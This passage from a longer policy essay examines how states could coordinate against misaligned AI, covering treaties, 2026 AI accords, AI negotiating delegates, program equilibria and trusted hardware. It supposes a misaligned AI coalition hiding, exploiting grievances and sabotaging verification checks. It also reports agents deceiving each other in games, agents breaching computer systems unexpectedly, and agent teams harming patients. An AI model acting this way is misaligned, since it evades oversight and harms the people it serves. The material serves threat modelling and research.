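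Countries postponed the hardest part of the WHO Pandemic Agreement, an annex on how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. The agreement could not open for signature until they had settled that annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications, so more than eighteen months after its adoption it still binds no country. The text also denies WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, so governments have kept authority over the measures that matter most in an emergency.

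### Do treaties usually work?

The legal scholar Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader review of treaties in 2022. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, the team spent ten years searching 11 databases. They went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with statistics, and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

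Researchers have concluded that treaties have mostly failed to achieve what their members intended, except in trade and finance, where they consistently worked. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that treaties on human rights and the environment may even have done harm. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child may have increased child labour.

Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators could change that might make other treaties more effective. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore suggest adding enforcement to treaties in areas such as the environment. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites the finding as a reason to doubt that a vaccine-sharing treaty would work without enforcement.

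Trade treaties may work better because members can punish cheating without much harm to themselves. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions and can bring claims against members that break their commitments. A government can't punish human rights abuses in the same way, since mistreating its own citizens wouldn't hurt a foreign dictator. In disarmament, one state's cheating endangers all the others, so independent inspection is important.

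Containing AI is more like disarmament than like trade. If one state fails to contain dangerous AI systems, the others can't usefully retaliate by doing the same. They would have to punish it another way, such as by refusing to sell it chips, much as the Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade to protect the ozone layer.

The review's findings may not hold for all treaties. It covers 224 studies, while more than 250,000 treaties exist. Researchers can study only treaties whose effects they can measure, and these may not be typical. *Lessons for COP30* wrongly describes the review as an analysis of 250,000 agreements.

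Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can also miss the benefits of a public good. If a treaty made the whole world 30% safer, both groups would gain equally and the comparison would show no effect. When nearly every country has joined, as with the ozone treaty, there may be no non-members left to compare. These are serious limitations for using this method to evaluate a treaty on misaligned AI.

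Human rights treaties may seem less effective than they are because they lead people to search harder for abuses. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors had become stricter over time, which hid real improvements. The benefits of trade treaties may be overestimated, since countries tend to sign them with partners with whom they already expect trade to grow. The effect of enforcement may also be overestimated, because governments accept penalties most readily when they plan to comply anyway.

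### Small numbers and survivors

The five cases in the table are too few to give a reliable success rate. If two of them count as clear successes, the underlying rate is probably between 5% and 85% by standard statistical methods. Even that range assumes someone picked the cases at random, but they are on the list because they are famous. A danger that governments dealt with quietly and early would probably be missing from it.

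Survival is also weak evidence of safety. No nuclear war has happened since 1945, but if the risk had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 44% chance of avoiding one for those 81 years. And because a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, people can only observe a history without one, however lucky they were to survive.

The smallpox virus also couldn't look for weak spots or offer bribes, as an AI coalition might. Climate agreements have had human opponents, including oil and coal companies that spent heavily on lobbying, so the climate record may be a better guide to what an AI coalition could do.

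But a thinking enemy might also make humans cooperate better than they have on climate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply and still fought Germany together, sharing weapons and coordinating major offensives. Germany's attacks were impossible to ignore, though, and a misaligned AI that understood this history would have good reason to stay inconspicuous as long as it could.

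### AI agreements in late 2026

Governments and companies made several promises about AI between September and December 2026. On 29 September, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House Accord with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

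On 3 December, the companies set dates for these steps, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor safety, and announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

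Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. The Accord also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer, and better audits at the six companies can't make up for carelessness elsewhere.

The Paris Call of 9 November is more international. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies that signed on the first day. Two weeks later, President Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). But as of the day after the signing, the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the signatories, even though the US Treasury secretary had joined the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris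 Call*, 2026).

Developers that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) promised to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The declaration also commits signatories to early warning systems and to outside testing of models "where appropriate", but it sets no common limit on risk. For joint responses to incidents, the signatories agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

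Macron has proposed a stronger measure: requiring companies to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. This is close to the mechanism Barrett uses to explain the ozone treaty. It might work on companies that need European customers. It would have less effect on a Chinese developer with a large home market, and the United States might treat it as a trade barrier and retaliate.

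The US and China have made some progress toward cooperation. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, after a September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks in November. Participants in RAND's rehearsals had wanted such a channel in place before a crisis. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

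Different groups of countries keep signing different declarations. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France didn't sign, though it hosted the Paris Call seven weeks later. Each new declaration is easy to join because it requires little of its signatories, and a government can choose the one that requires the least.

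At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged countries to develop a single global framework for managing AI risks within a year and to include independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would be very fast compared with the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed thirteen years after scientists first warned about CFCs. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold countries to his timetable.

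Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico article, lists obstacles that include American reservations, China's ambitions and a very tight timetable.

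The G20 has an advantage over the Paris meeting because the US and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either could block the compact or weaken it. Compliance would also be harder to check than it was for ozone, because inspectors can measure how many tonnes of CFCs a factory makes, but nobody can yet measure whether an AI system is safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has warned there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems.

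## Can AI negotiators make agreement cheaper?

Some deals that would benefit everyone never happen because arranging them costs too much. In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties to a dispute would agree on whatever created the most value, regardless of whom the law favoured. Suppose a factory's smoke does $150 of damage a month to a neighbour, and a filter would cost the factory $100 a month. The factory fits the filter if the neighbour has a right to clean air. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbour can pay it $125 a month to fit one, so the smoke stops either way and the law only affects who pays.

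But if the law favours the factory and arranging the deal costs $60 a month, the smoke continues, because the filter would gain the two sides only $50. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. They arise because people have to find each other, learn what everyone wants, haggle, draft a contract and check that the others keep to it. An AI delegate, meaning an aligned AI that negotiates or acts for one principal in dealings with others, might do much of this work for the price of some computing time.

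### Which costs might fall

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes an ambitious case for AI delegates that negotiate for people in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. For example, the delegate of a family whose child has asthma could charge diesel trucks for using the family's street, and each truck's delegate would pay or choose another route. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the delegates of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price.

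In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to cut many of the same costs in ordinary markets. Agents could also make better market designs practical. Some matching methods work well only if each person ranks thousands of options, which is too much work for a human but not for an agent that knows the person's tastes.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools for this kind of bargaining. Its *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes how agents with competing aims could make secure agreements without a middleman. Today, sharing sensitive data safely takes custom legal agreements and specialist cryptography, which a drug company can afford but a small clinic can't. ARIA hopes agents could set up such an exchange in seconds.

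| Cost | Krier | Shahidi and colleagues | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding partners | Delegates form huge coalitions almost instantly | Agents compare every option | Agents find each other without a shared platform |
| Learning preferences | Delegates keep learning what their users want | Agents infer rankings from descriptions and past choices | Agents turn vague wishes into precise security rules |
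| Haggling | Delegates settle countless tiny payments | Bargaining costs less but may last longer | Agents combine their rules into a joint policy |
| Drafting | Contracts can fit very specific situations | Contracts cost less to write | Agents design a security protocol for each deal |
| Monitoring | Escrow and reputation systems, with courts behind them | Enforcement and identity checks cost less | Cryptography or secure hardware proves compliance |

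ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography might help misaligned agents collude against humans. Better tools for making agreements make coordination easier for both sides. Humans may benefit more, because they have more disagreements to settle than copies of one AI with a common aim.

### A thousand firms pool their security data

Suppose a thousand firms could share reports of attacks on their networks, and each firm's reports would save every other member $40 a year. A full pool would save each firm about $40,000 a year. The costs of taking part might look like this:

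| Yearly cost per firm | Without AI delegates | With AI delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and vetting members | $5,000 | $500 |
| Working out what it can safely share | $15,000 | $2,000 |
| Haggling | $10,000 | $500 |
| Drafting contracts | $10,000 | $500 |
| Checking that others comply | $10,000 | $1,500 |
| Total | $50,000 | $5,000 |

Without delegates, a firm would need 1,250 partners to break even, but only 999 are available. With delegates, a firm profits from joining once 125 others have joined, and each member of a full pool gains about $35,000 a year.

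Suppose honest reporting also costs a firm $8,000 a year, because its reports reveal weaknesses to rivals and customers. An honest member still gains about $27,000. But a firm that leaves out its most embarrassing attacks saves the $8,000 and still receives everyone else's reports. If every firm does this, the pool loses much of its value, and making the haggling even cheaper wouldn't help.

Audits could help. If the pool shuts out a firm caught cheating for the following year, that firm loses about $27,000, so honesty is more profitable as long as audits catch at least 30% of cheats. The delegates could agree on this rule in minutes. The auditor would still have to see records that the firms want to hide, and whether technical tools can avoid this is a separate problem.

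### Experiments with AI negotiators

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with an AI mediator. The researchers trained a system, known as the Habermas Machine, to write statements that groups of people with differing political views could endorse. It drafted a statement from their opinions, then revised it in response to their criticisms. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. However, they gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas members of a defence pact would have to contribute money and chips.

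In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents over a chair, a rental contract and a job. All the agents used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Agents with friendly, sympathetic instructions reached agreement more often. In the negotiations with several issues to trade off, they also earned more points for themselves and created more value overall. But in the deals that were reached, friendly agents got less and domineering agents got more.

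When states negotiate a common defence, failing to agree would usually be worse than accepting mediocre terms, so they have reason to send friendly delegates. But a state that expects the others to send friendly delegates may be tempted to send a domineering one.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants rated the deals as fair on average. One participant ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Still, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

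Finding the right partner in a large market has proved harder. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave customers' agents the three best matches. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

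The models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a good offer. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may search better. But a bias towards early offers would be dangerous if the AI coalition could reply faster than human governments.

### When everyone has a separate agent

Loyal delegates can still produce poor results for the group. Paliskara and colleagues' experiments with a shared computing budget were part of a larger study of 77 scenarios in four settings. In all four settings, a single agent serving everyone did better than a team of agents that each served one user.

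In one setting, a fully booked clinic, an agent had to rebook a routine patient to fit in an urgent one. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents managed this for 70.5% of urgent patients, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. The teams did about 11 points better when they couldn't message each other and had only shared patient notes, so easier communication wasn't the solution. Clear instructions helped much more. The teams succeeded 95.3% of the time when the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call.

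In another setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one member had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In nearly every team, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often placed it before the message arrived. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without it. Putting one agent in sole charge of ordering made almost no difference.

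Even rivals should be able to accept a rule about reading messages, since it favours nobody, but priorities are more contentious. In a third setting, four users' agents competed to get software fixes approved before a deadline. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, and about 97% once they had the release manager's order of priority. Rival states would have to agree on such an order before their agents could use it.

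Delegates may also misrepresent the people around them. In more than half of the group-order episodes, teams of Claude agents made at least one claim about a person that their information didn't support. Another Claude model judged the claims, and nobody checked its judgements against human judgements.

Agents can neglect a shared interest even when they all work for the same client. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. They worked either alone or in a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage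 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs.

The main cause appears to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it if they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The pattern was weaker in a second task that involved building a news recommender, where Mythos Preview teams did only 3 points worse than single agents.

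The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification together with a safety lead, one agent with the authority to change anyone's work. This brought teams up to the level of single agents in the sepsis task with every model, and close to that level in the news task with all but one model. Group chats, mutual reviews, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help.

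Delegates for a thousand firms could easily make the same mistake, with each checking its own firm's interests and nobody checking whether the pool could stop an attack. The firms might agree on a safety lead, but rival states would find it much harder to let an outsider change their systems. An AI coalition with a single aim could appoint a lead without any member losing out.

### Conflicts that cheap bargaining leaves in place

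*Teaming Up with AI* distinguishes coordination from cooperation. Drivers coordinate when they agree on which side of the road to use, and cooperate when they stay on that side even though they could overtake by crossing over. AI delegates should be very good at coordination, and sometimes they need only a little help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents choosing between services left capacity unused. For both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, the loss was smaller when each agent in a group received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, a remedy that requires no one to give anything up.

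Cooperation is harder because the parties can gain by cheating or lying. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could each privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and software could turn these into one joint offer. He thinks the owners would then do best to answer honestly, since they all receive the same price, but an owner whose answer sets that price can gain by overstating it. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay each of them up to $50,000. If all three must agree, the common price has to be at least $30,000. The third owner can raise it to $45,000 by claiming to need that much, but risks losing the deal if the developer's limit is lower than expected.

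Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem, and their proof holds however fast the negotiators are. Krier's other remedy is to charge people a regular fee based on the price they claim, so that exaggerating costs them money. A city could collect such a fee from homeowners, but no authority could collect it from a great power.

Krier's scheme depends on a state in other ways too. Courts must enforce the delegates' contracts, and somebody must decide who starts with which rights. States could have reason to fight over those starting rights. If a country has the right to train dangerous AI systems unless others pay it not to, it can make money by threatening to train them. If it must instead pay everyone it endangers, it may deny that there is any danger.

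Krier also accepts that nobody can bargain with an attacker who wants to release a deadly pathogen, and leaves such threats to the state. A misaligned AI coalition might be willing to bargain, but no court could hold it to a deal once it had won. So easier bargaining would mostly help humans organise their defence.

### Cheaper bluffing, lobbying and delay

AI delegates also make hard bargaining easier, because an agent can keep many negotiations going for months, while a human negotiator gets tired and has other things to do. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to make some bargaining last longer and expect agents to withhold information to get better prices.

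If each month of bargaining wastes less, states may bargain for longer and lose the whole saving. This happened in the war of attrition over who pays for a joint defence, where the two states held out longer and wasted just as much in total. AI delegates could do more good by quickly working out an equal split.

Lobbying has a similar problem. Suppose two equally strong lobbies compete over a safety law in the kind of contest Tullock described, and AI cuts the cost of their efforts by 90%. Each lobby makes ten times the effort for the same money and still wins half the time, but officials have ten times as many submissions to read. Shahidi and colleagues describe this kind of congestion in hiring, where AI makes it so easy to write a tailored application that employers can't pick out the right candidate.

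One reader of Krier's essay pointed out that some transaction costs are useful because people who accept them show that they care. A politician can infer from a thousand handwritten letters that the senders care about an issue, but can't infer the same from a thousand automatic ones. Shahidi and colleagues suggest restoring some transaction costs, for example by charging for each post on social media. However, a fee large enough to deter a rich lobby might silence a poor one.

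### Who gets the better delegate

In Project Deal, Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model in two of four parallel markets. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did and bought it for $2.45 less, in markets where the average price was about $20. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, so people with the weaker model couldn't make up the difference by instructing it to try harder.

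Participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated deals by both models as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had used each model once preferred their results with Haiku. A small state with a weak delegate might likewise sign a bad agreement without realising it. If the state found out later, it would have a grievance that an AI coalition could exploit.

Delegates may become more equal over time, since copying software costs almost nothing. But if an agent bargains better with more computing power, rich principals can buy an advantage when the stakes are high. Krier proposes public vouchers that would give everyone a basic delegate, much as courts provide public defenders. A small state could demand more, such as the same model and computing budget for both sides. A great power would normally have little reason to agree, but it might agree if it needed the small state's help to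 contain dangerous AI.

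## Can rivals use AI to prove promises and share secrets safely?

Fast bargaining does little for a state that can't prove it will keep its promises, or can't show a rival one fact without revealing another. Software may help with both problems. One program can read another's code before making a deal with it, and people can erase a program that has seen secret information, while they can't erase a diplomat's memory.

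### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program reads the other player's program and then acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma over defence, states A and B each gain 1 unit if both contribute and nothing if neither does. A state that holds back while the other contributes gains 2. Suppose both states submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, contribute. Otherwise, hold back."

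Both programs contribute, and each state gains 1. If A submits any other program, B's program doesn't contribute and A gets 0 at best. The same holds for B, so neither state has a reason to change its program, even though they play only once and no court enforces the result. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to a 1984 paper by McAfee, which predates Tennenholtz's work.

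The identical-program rule breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, would make the programs stop cooperating. States that wrote their programs separately would never match, so they would have to agree on one program beforehand, including how it divides the costs, which is the bargaining problem they started with.

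### Cooperating without identical code

Later researchers looked for programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program that contributes only if it can prove that the other one will contribute. Two such programs seem to be stuck, since each must first prove that the other will contribute.

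Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, resolves the impasse. It says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs contribute. The system can prove from the programs' code that if a proof of this statement existed, both programs would find it and contribute, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself, so both programs contribute. Real programs can only search for proofs up to some length, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

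In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues checked this result with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They also settled an open problem about what happens when a suspicious program meets a trusting one. The suspicious program contributes only if it can prove that the other will contribute, while the trusting program contributes unless it can prove that the other will hold back. The trusting program contributes alone, so a state dealing with a rival should probably demand proof that the rival will contribute.

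Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that contributes outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these meet, each simulation starts another, but after about 20 steps on average one of them contributes outright, and all the others copy it. A state that always held back against such a program would gain 2 units 5% of the time, or 0.1 on average, compared with 1 from cooperating. The method is hard to extend to three players, because each simulation starts nearly two more and the number of simulations grows exponentially.

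### Verifying a real AI system

These programs are a few lines long, but nobody can prove much about how a large AI model will behave, so a rival would have to rely on partial checks. Duclaux and colleagues proved that partial checks can be useless. Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. Then, leaving aside random strategies, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, so in a prisoner's dilemma nobody cooperates.

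Testing has this weakness, since a delegate could pass every test and still break the deal in a situation the tests didn't cover. Partial knowledge can still help, though. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation increased as programs learned more about each other.

Hardware can at least show which program is running. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer chip that the computer's owner can't read or alter. In a process called remote attestation, it signs a digital fingerprint of the program inside it, along with a random number from whoever is checking, so nobody can reuse an old signature. This suits the identical-program rule rather well, because fingerprints match only if the programs are identical. Two states could build one delegate together, and each could check that the other was running it with the agreed instructions.

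The fingerprint doesn't show what the delegate will do in a new situation, or stop a state from running the promised delegate and ignoring it. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) consider the need to show that the shared code governs a player's behaviour an obstacle. Sharing code can also reveal secrets, such as the worst terms a state would accept, so they suggest keeping the code for a player's strategy separate from its private information. They doubt that AI systems from different developers could read each other's commitments unless the developers coordinated. Current language models would also need watching, because some cooperated and some deceived each other when researchers let them play games with open code, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

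### Racing to commit

Rivals that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's 1956 argument that a bargainer can gain by committing irreversibly to a position. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives a small example in which a player raises its payoff from 2 to 3 just by truthfully announcing what it will do later.

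Suppose a joint defence is worth 10 units to each of two states and costs 12 in total. If they share the cost equally, each gains 4. But if A's delegate first commits to paying no more than 3, B has to pay the other 9 or go without. B pays and gains 1, while A gains 7. If both delegates make this commitment before hearing from each other, they offer only 6 units between them and the states get no defence. With these numbers, each state should commit early unless it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same.

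AI delegates would speed up the race to commit first, since a delegate can commit itself within moments of starting up. States could program their delegates to ignore any commitment a rival made before talks began, which would remove the reward for committing early. However, ignoring early commitments is itself an early commitment, and two stubborn delegates may still clash if they disagree about what split is fair.

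*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* mentions a partial remedy from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who identified restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed not to leave any party worse off. Cruder fixes can backfire. If the two states agreed that clashing delegates would fund a small emergency defence, worth half a unit to each state after costs, a clash would be less harmful. But each state would then commit early unless it was more than 86% sure that the other would.

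### Inspect, report and erase

A state may want to reveal one fact but can't do so without revealing another. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt, country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places country 2 has left exposed. Country 1 would launch a surprise attack if it knew which place was exposed, but it wouldn't risk one on a guess. So even a strong country 2 keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and the two go to war.

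Now suppose each country can submit a program that examines the other's program and then decides what to reveal and to whom. Country 2's program could reveal everything to a program that will accept the agreed split and leave the exposed place alone. It would reveal nothing to any other program and would punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that with such programs, an achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives every player at least as much as that player could secure while the others punished it. This includes efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out for ordinary bargaining. Traders in that theorem can lie about their values, whereas these programs disclose facts that the other side can verify.

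DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a version that doesn't need identical programs. It sometimes cooperates unconditionally, which a cheater can exploit. If it does so 1% of the time, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by cheating. They describe all this as an ideal standard that no current institution or AI system meets.

To put it into practice, they suggest that each side place a copy of its AI in a secure box. The copies inspect each other's code and report only what both sides have agreed to release. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

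Such a box would help in the earlier example of two states dividing 100 units, where A doesn't know whether B's chance of winning a war is 40% or 70%. The copies examine B's military files and report only B's share. If the two states split the savings from peace equally, a weak B gets 40 and a strong B gets 70. A can work out B's strength from that share but learns nothing about B's exposed bases. A weak B might prefer not to use the box, but refusing would suggest that it was weak.

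*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to inventions. An inventor has to show an invention to sell it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. In the proposed scheme, AI agents for both sides examine the invention and bargain inside trusted hardware. The hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

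Suppose a laboratory has invented a test for misalignment that is worth $100 million to a rival but only $40 million to the laboratory if it keeps the test to itself. In the model, the agents split the $60 million gain equally, so the rival pays $70 million. Without the scheme, the laboratory reveals nothing and the rival still has no test, which may be dangerous for everyone.

Erasing an agent doesn't protect a secret if somebody has kept a copy. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that software agents could keep hidden copies of what they learned unless technology prevents it. The answers that rivals agree to release also leak information. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one site among a million, so rivals would have to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

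The agents must also believe that the box is secure. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to sell an invention and scored how much each one revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything:

| What the model was told | Average score |
|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in secure hardware | 0.45 |
| It is in secure hardware, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
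| It is in secure hardware, but the check fails | 0.09 |

A failed check made all ten models more secretive. A successful one made seven more open and three less open. The checks were invented, and none of the models was in secure hardware. Still, if real delegates reacted this way, an AI coalition could stop rivals from sharing information by making the check fail, without breaking into the hardware.

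In an earlier trial, Bottazzi and Park let AI players of the board game *Diplomacy* negotiate in confidence, expecting stronger alliances. The players sent fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances than before.

### What each tool requires people to trust

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose B claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. B covers the map, and A picks one border and uncovers the regions on either side, which should have different colours. B then swaps the colours at random, covers the map again, and A picks another border. A never learns the colouring, because the colours change every time. But if the map has 100 borders and B is lying, B has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 rounds.

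Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from private data. For example, ten states could find out how many AI chips they own in total. Each state splits its number into ten random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Every state then announces the sum of the parts it holds, and those ten sums add up to the total. A state's own number stays secret unless the other nine pool what they know.

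Both methods need an exact question. Rivals often have vaguer ones, such as whether a laboratory's records show that it takes containment seriously. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the trusted third party. The parties agree on a model, a question and a list of permitted answers. The model reads the private data, gives one of those answers and keeps no memory of what it read. In one example, a regulator learns only a "yes" or "no" on whether a company stores customers' data dangerously.

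| Tool | Best suited to | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proving an exact claim about private data | The mathematics and the software |
| Multi-party computation | Calculating an exact result from several parties' data | The mathematics, and often that too few parties will collude |
| Trusted hardware | Running an agreed program in private | The chip's maker and the program |
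| Trusted model | Judging documents, code or recordings | The model's judgement, and the system that seals and erases it |

In principle, cryptography could also hide the data while a large model processes them, so rivals would not need to trust a chip maker. But Duddu and He (2026) report in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that this takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or piece of a word). At 300 seconds per token, a 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half days. By contrast, Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which a model in trusted hardware ran at most 7% slower than usual.

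Duddu and He built a working system that runs a model in trusted hardware. They found that the hardware alone wasn't enough, because the model could still reveal secrets in its answers. So they trained the model to resist trick questions and added a monitor that rewords any answer containing sensitive information. They assume that everyone trusts the hardware's manufacturer, and they don't address side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from a chip's timing or power use. The manufacturers they name, Intel and Nvidia, are American, so China might reasonably refuse to trust them.

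One way around this is to divide a secret among several manufacturers' hardware, so that nobody can read it unless a certain number of them collude. Stephenson and colleagues calculate how valuable a secret this could protect. If k manufacturers must collude, each has a chance p of being caught, and each pays a penalty C if anyone is, the secret is safe up to a value of

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

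If cheating carries a 50% chance of being caught and a penalty of $1 billion, one manufacturer can protect a secret worth $1 billion, and three can protect one worth $21 billion. But a government that ordered its manufacturers to cheat could pay the penalty for them, and the positions of a country's nuclear submarines are worth far more than $21 billion.

Trusted models add the risk of a wrong answer. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check three-colourings like the one B claimed to have. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were correct, but it recognised only 14% of all the correct ones. Current models are much more capable, but they still don't prove that their judgements are right. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at writing code to do the check. Rivals could use such code for questions that can be stated exactly, since both sides can read it before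 they run it.

### When the host cheats

Somebody has to run the system that checks everyone's actions, and rivals may not trust anyone to do it. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested an alternative called CoordX in a simulated town where ten AI agents could work and vote, but also steal from or attack each other. They ran 79 main simulations in four studies and registered their hypotheses in advance.

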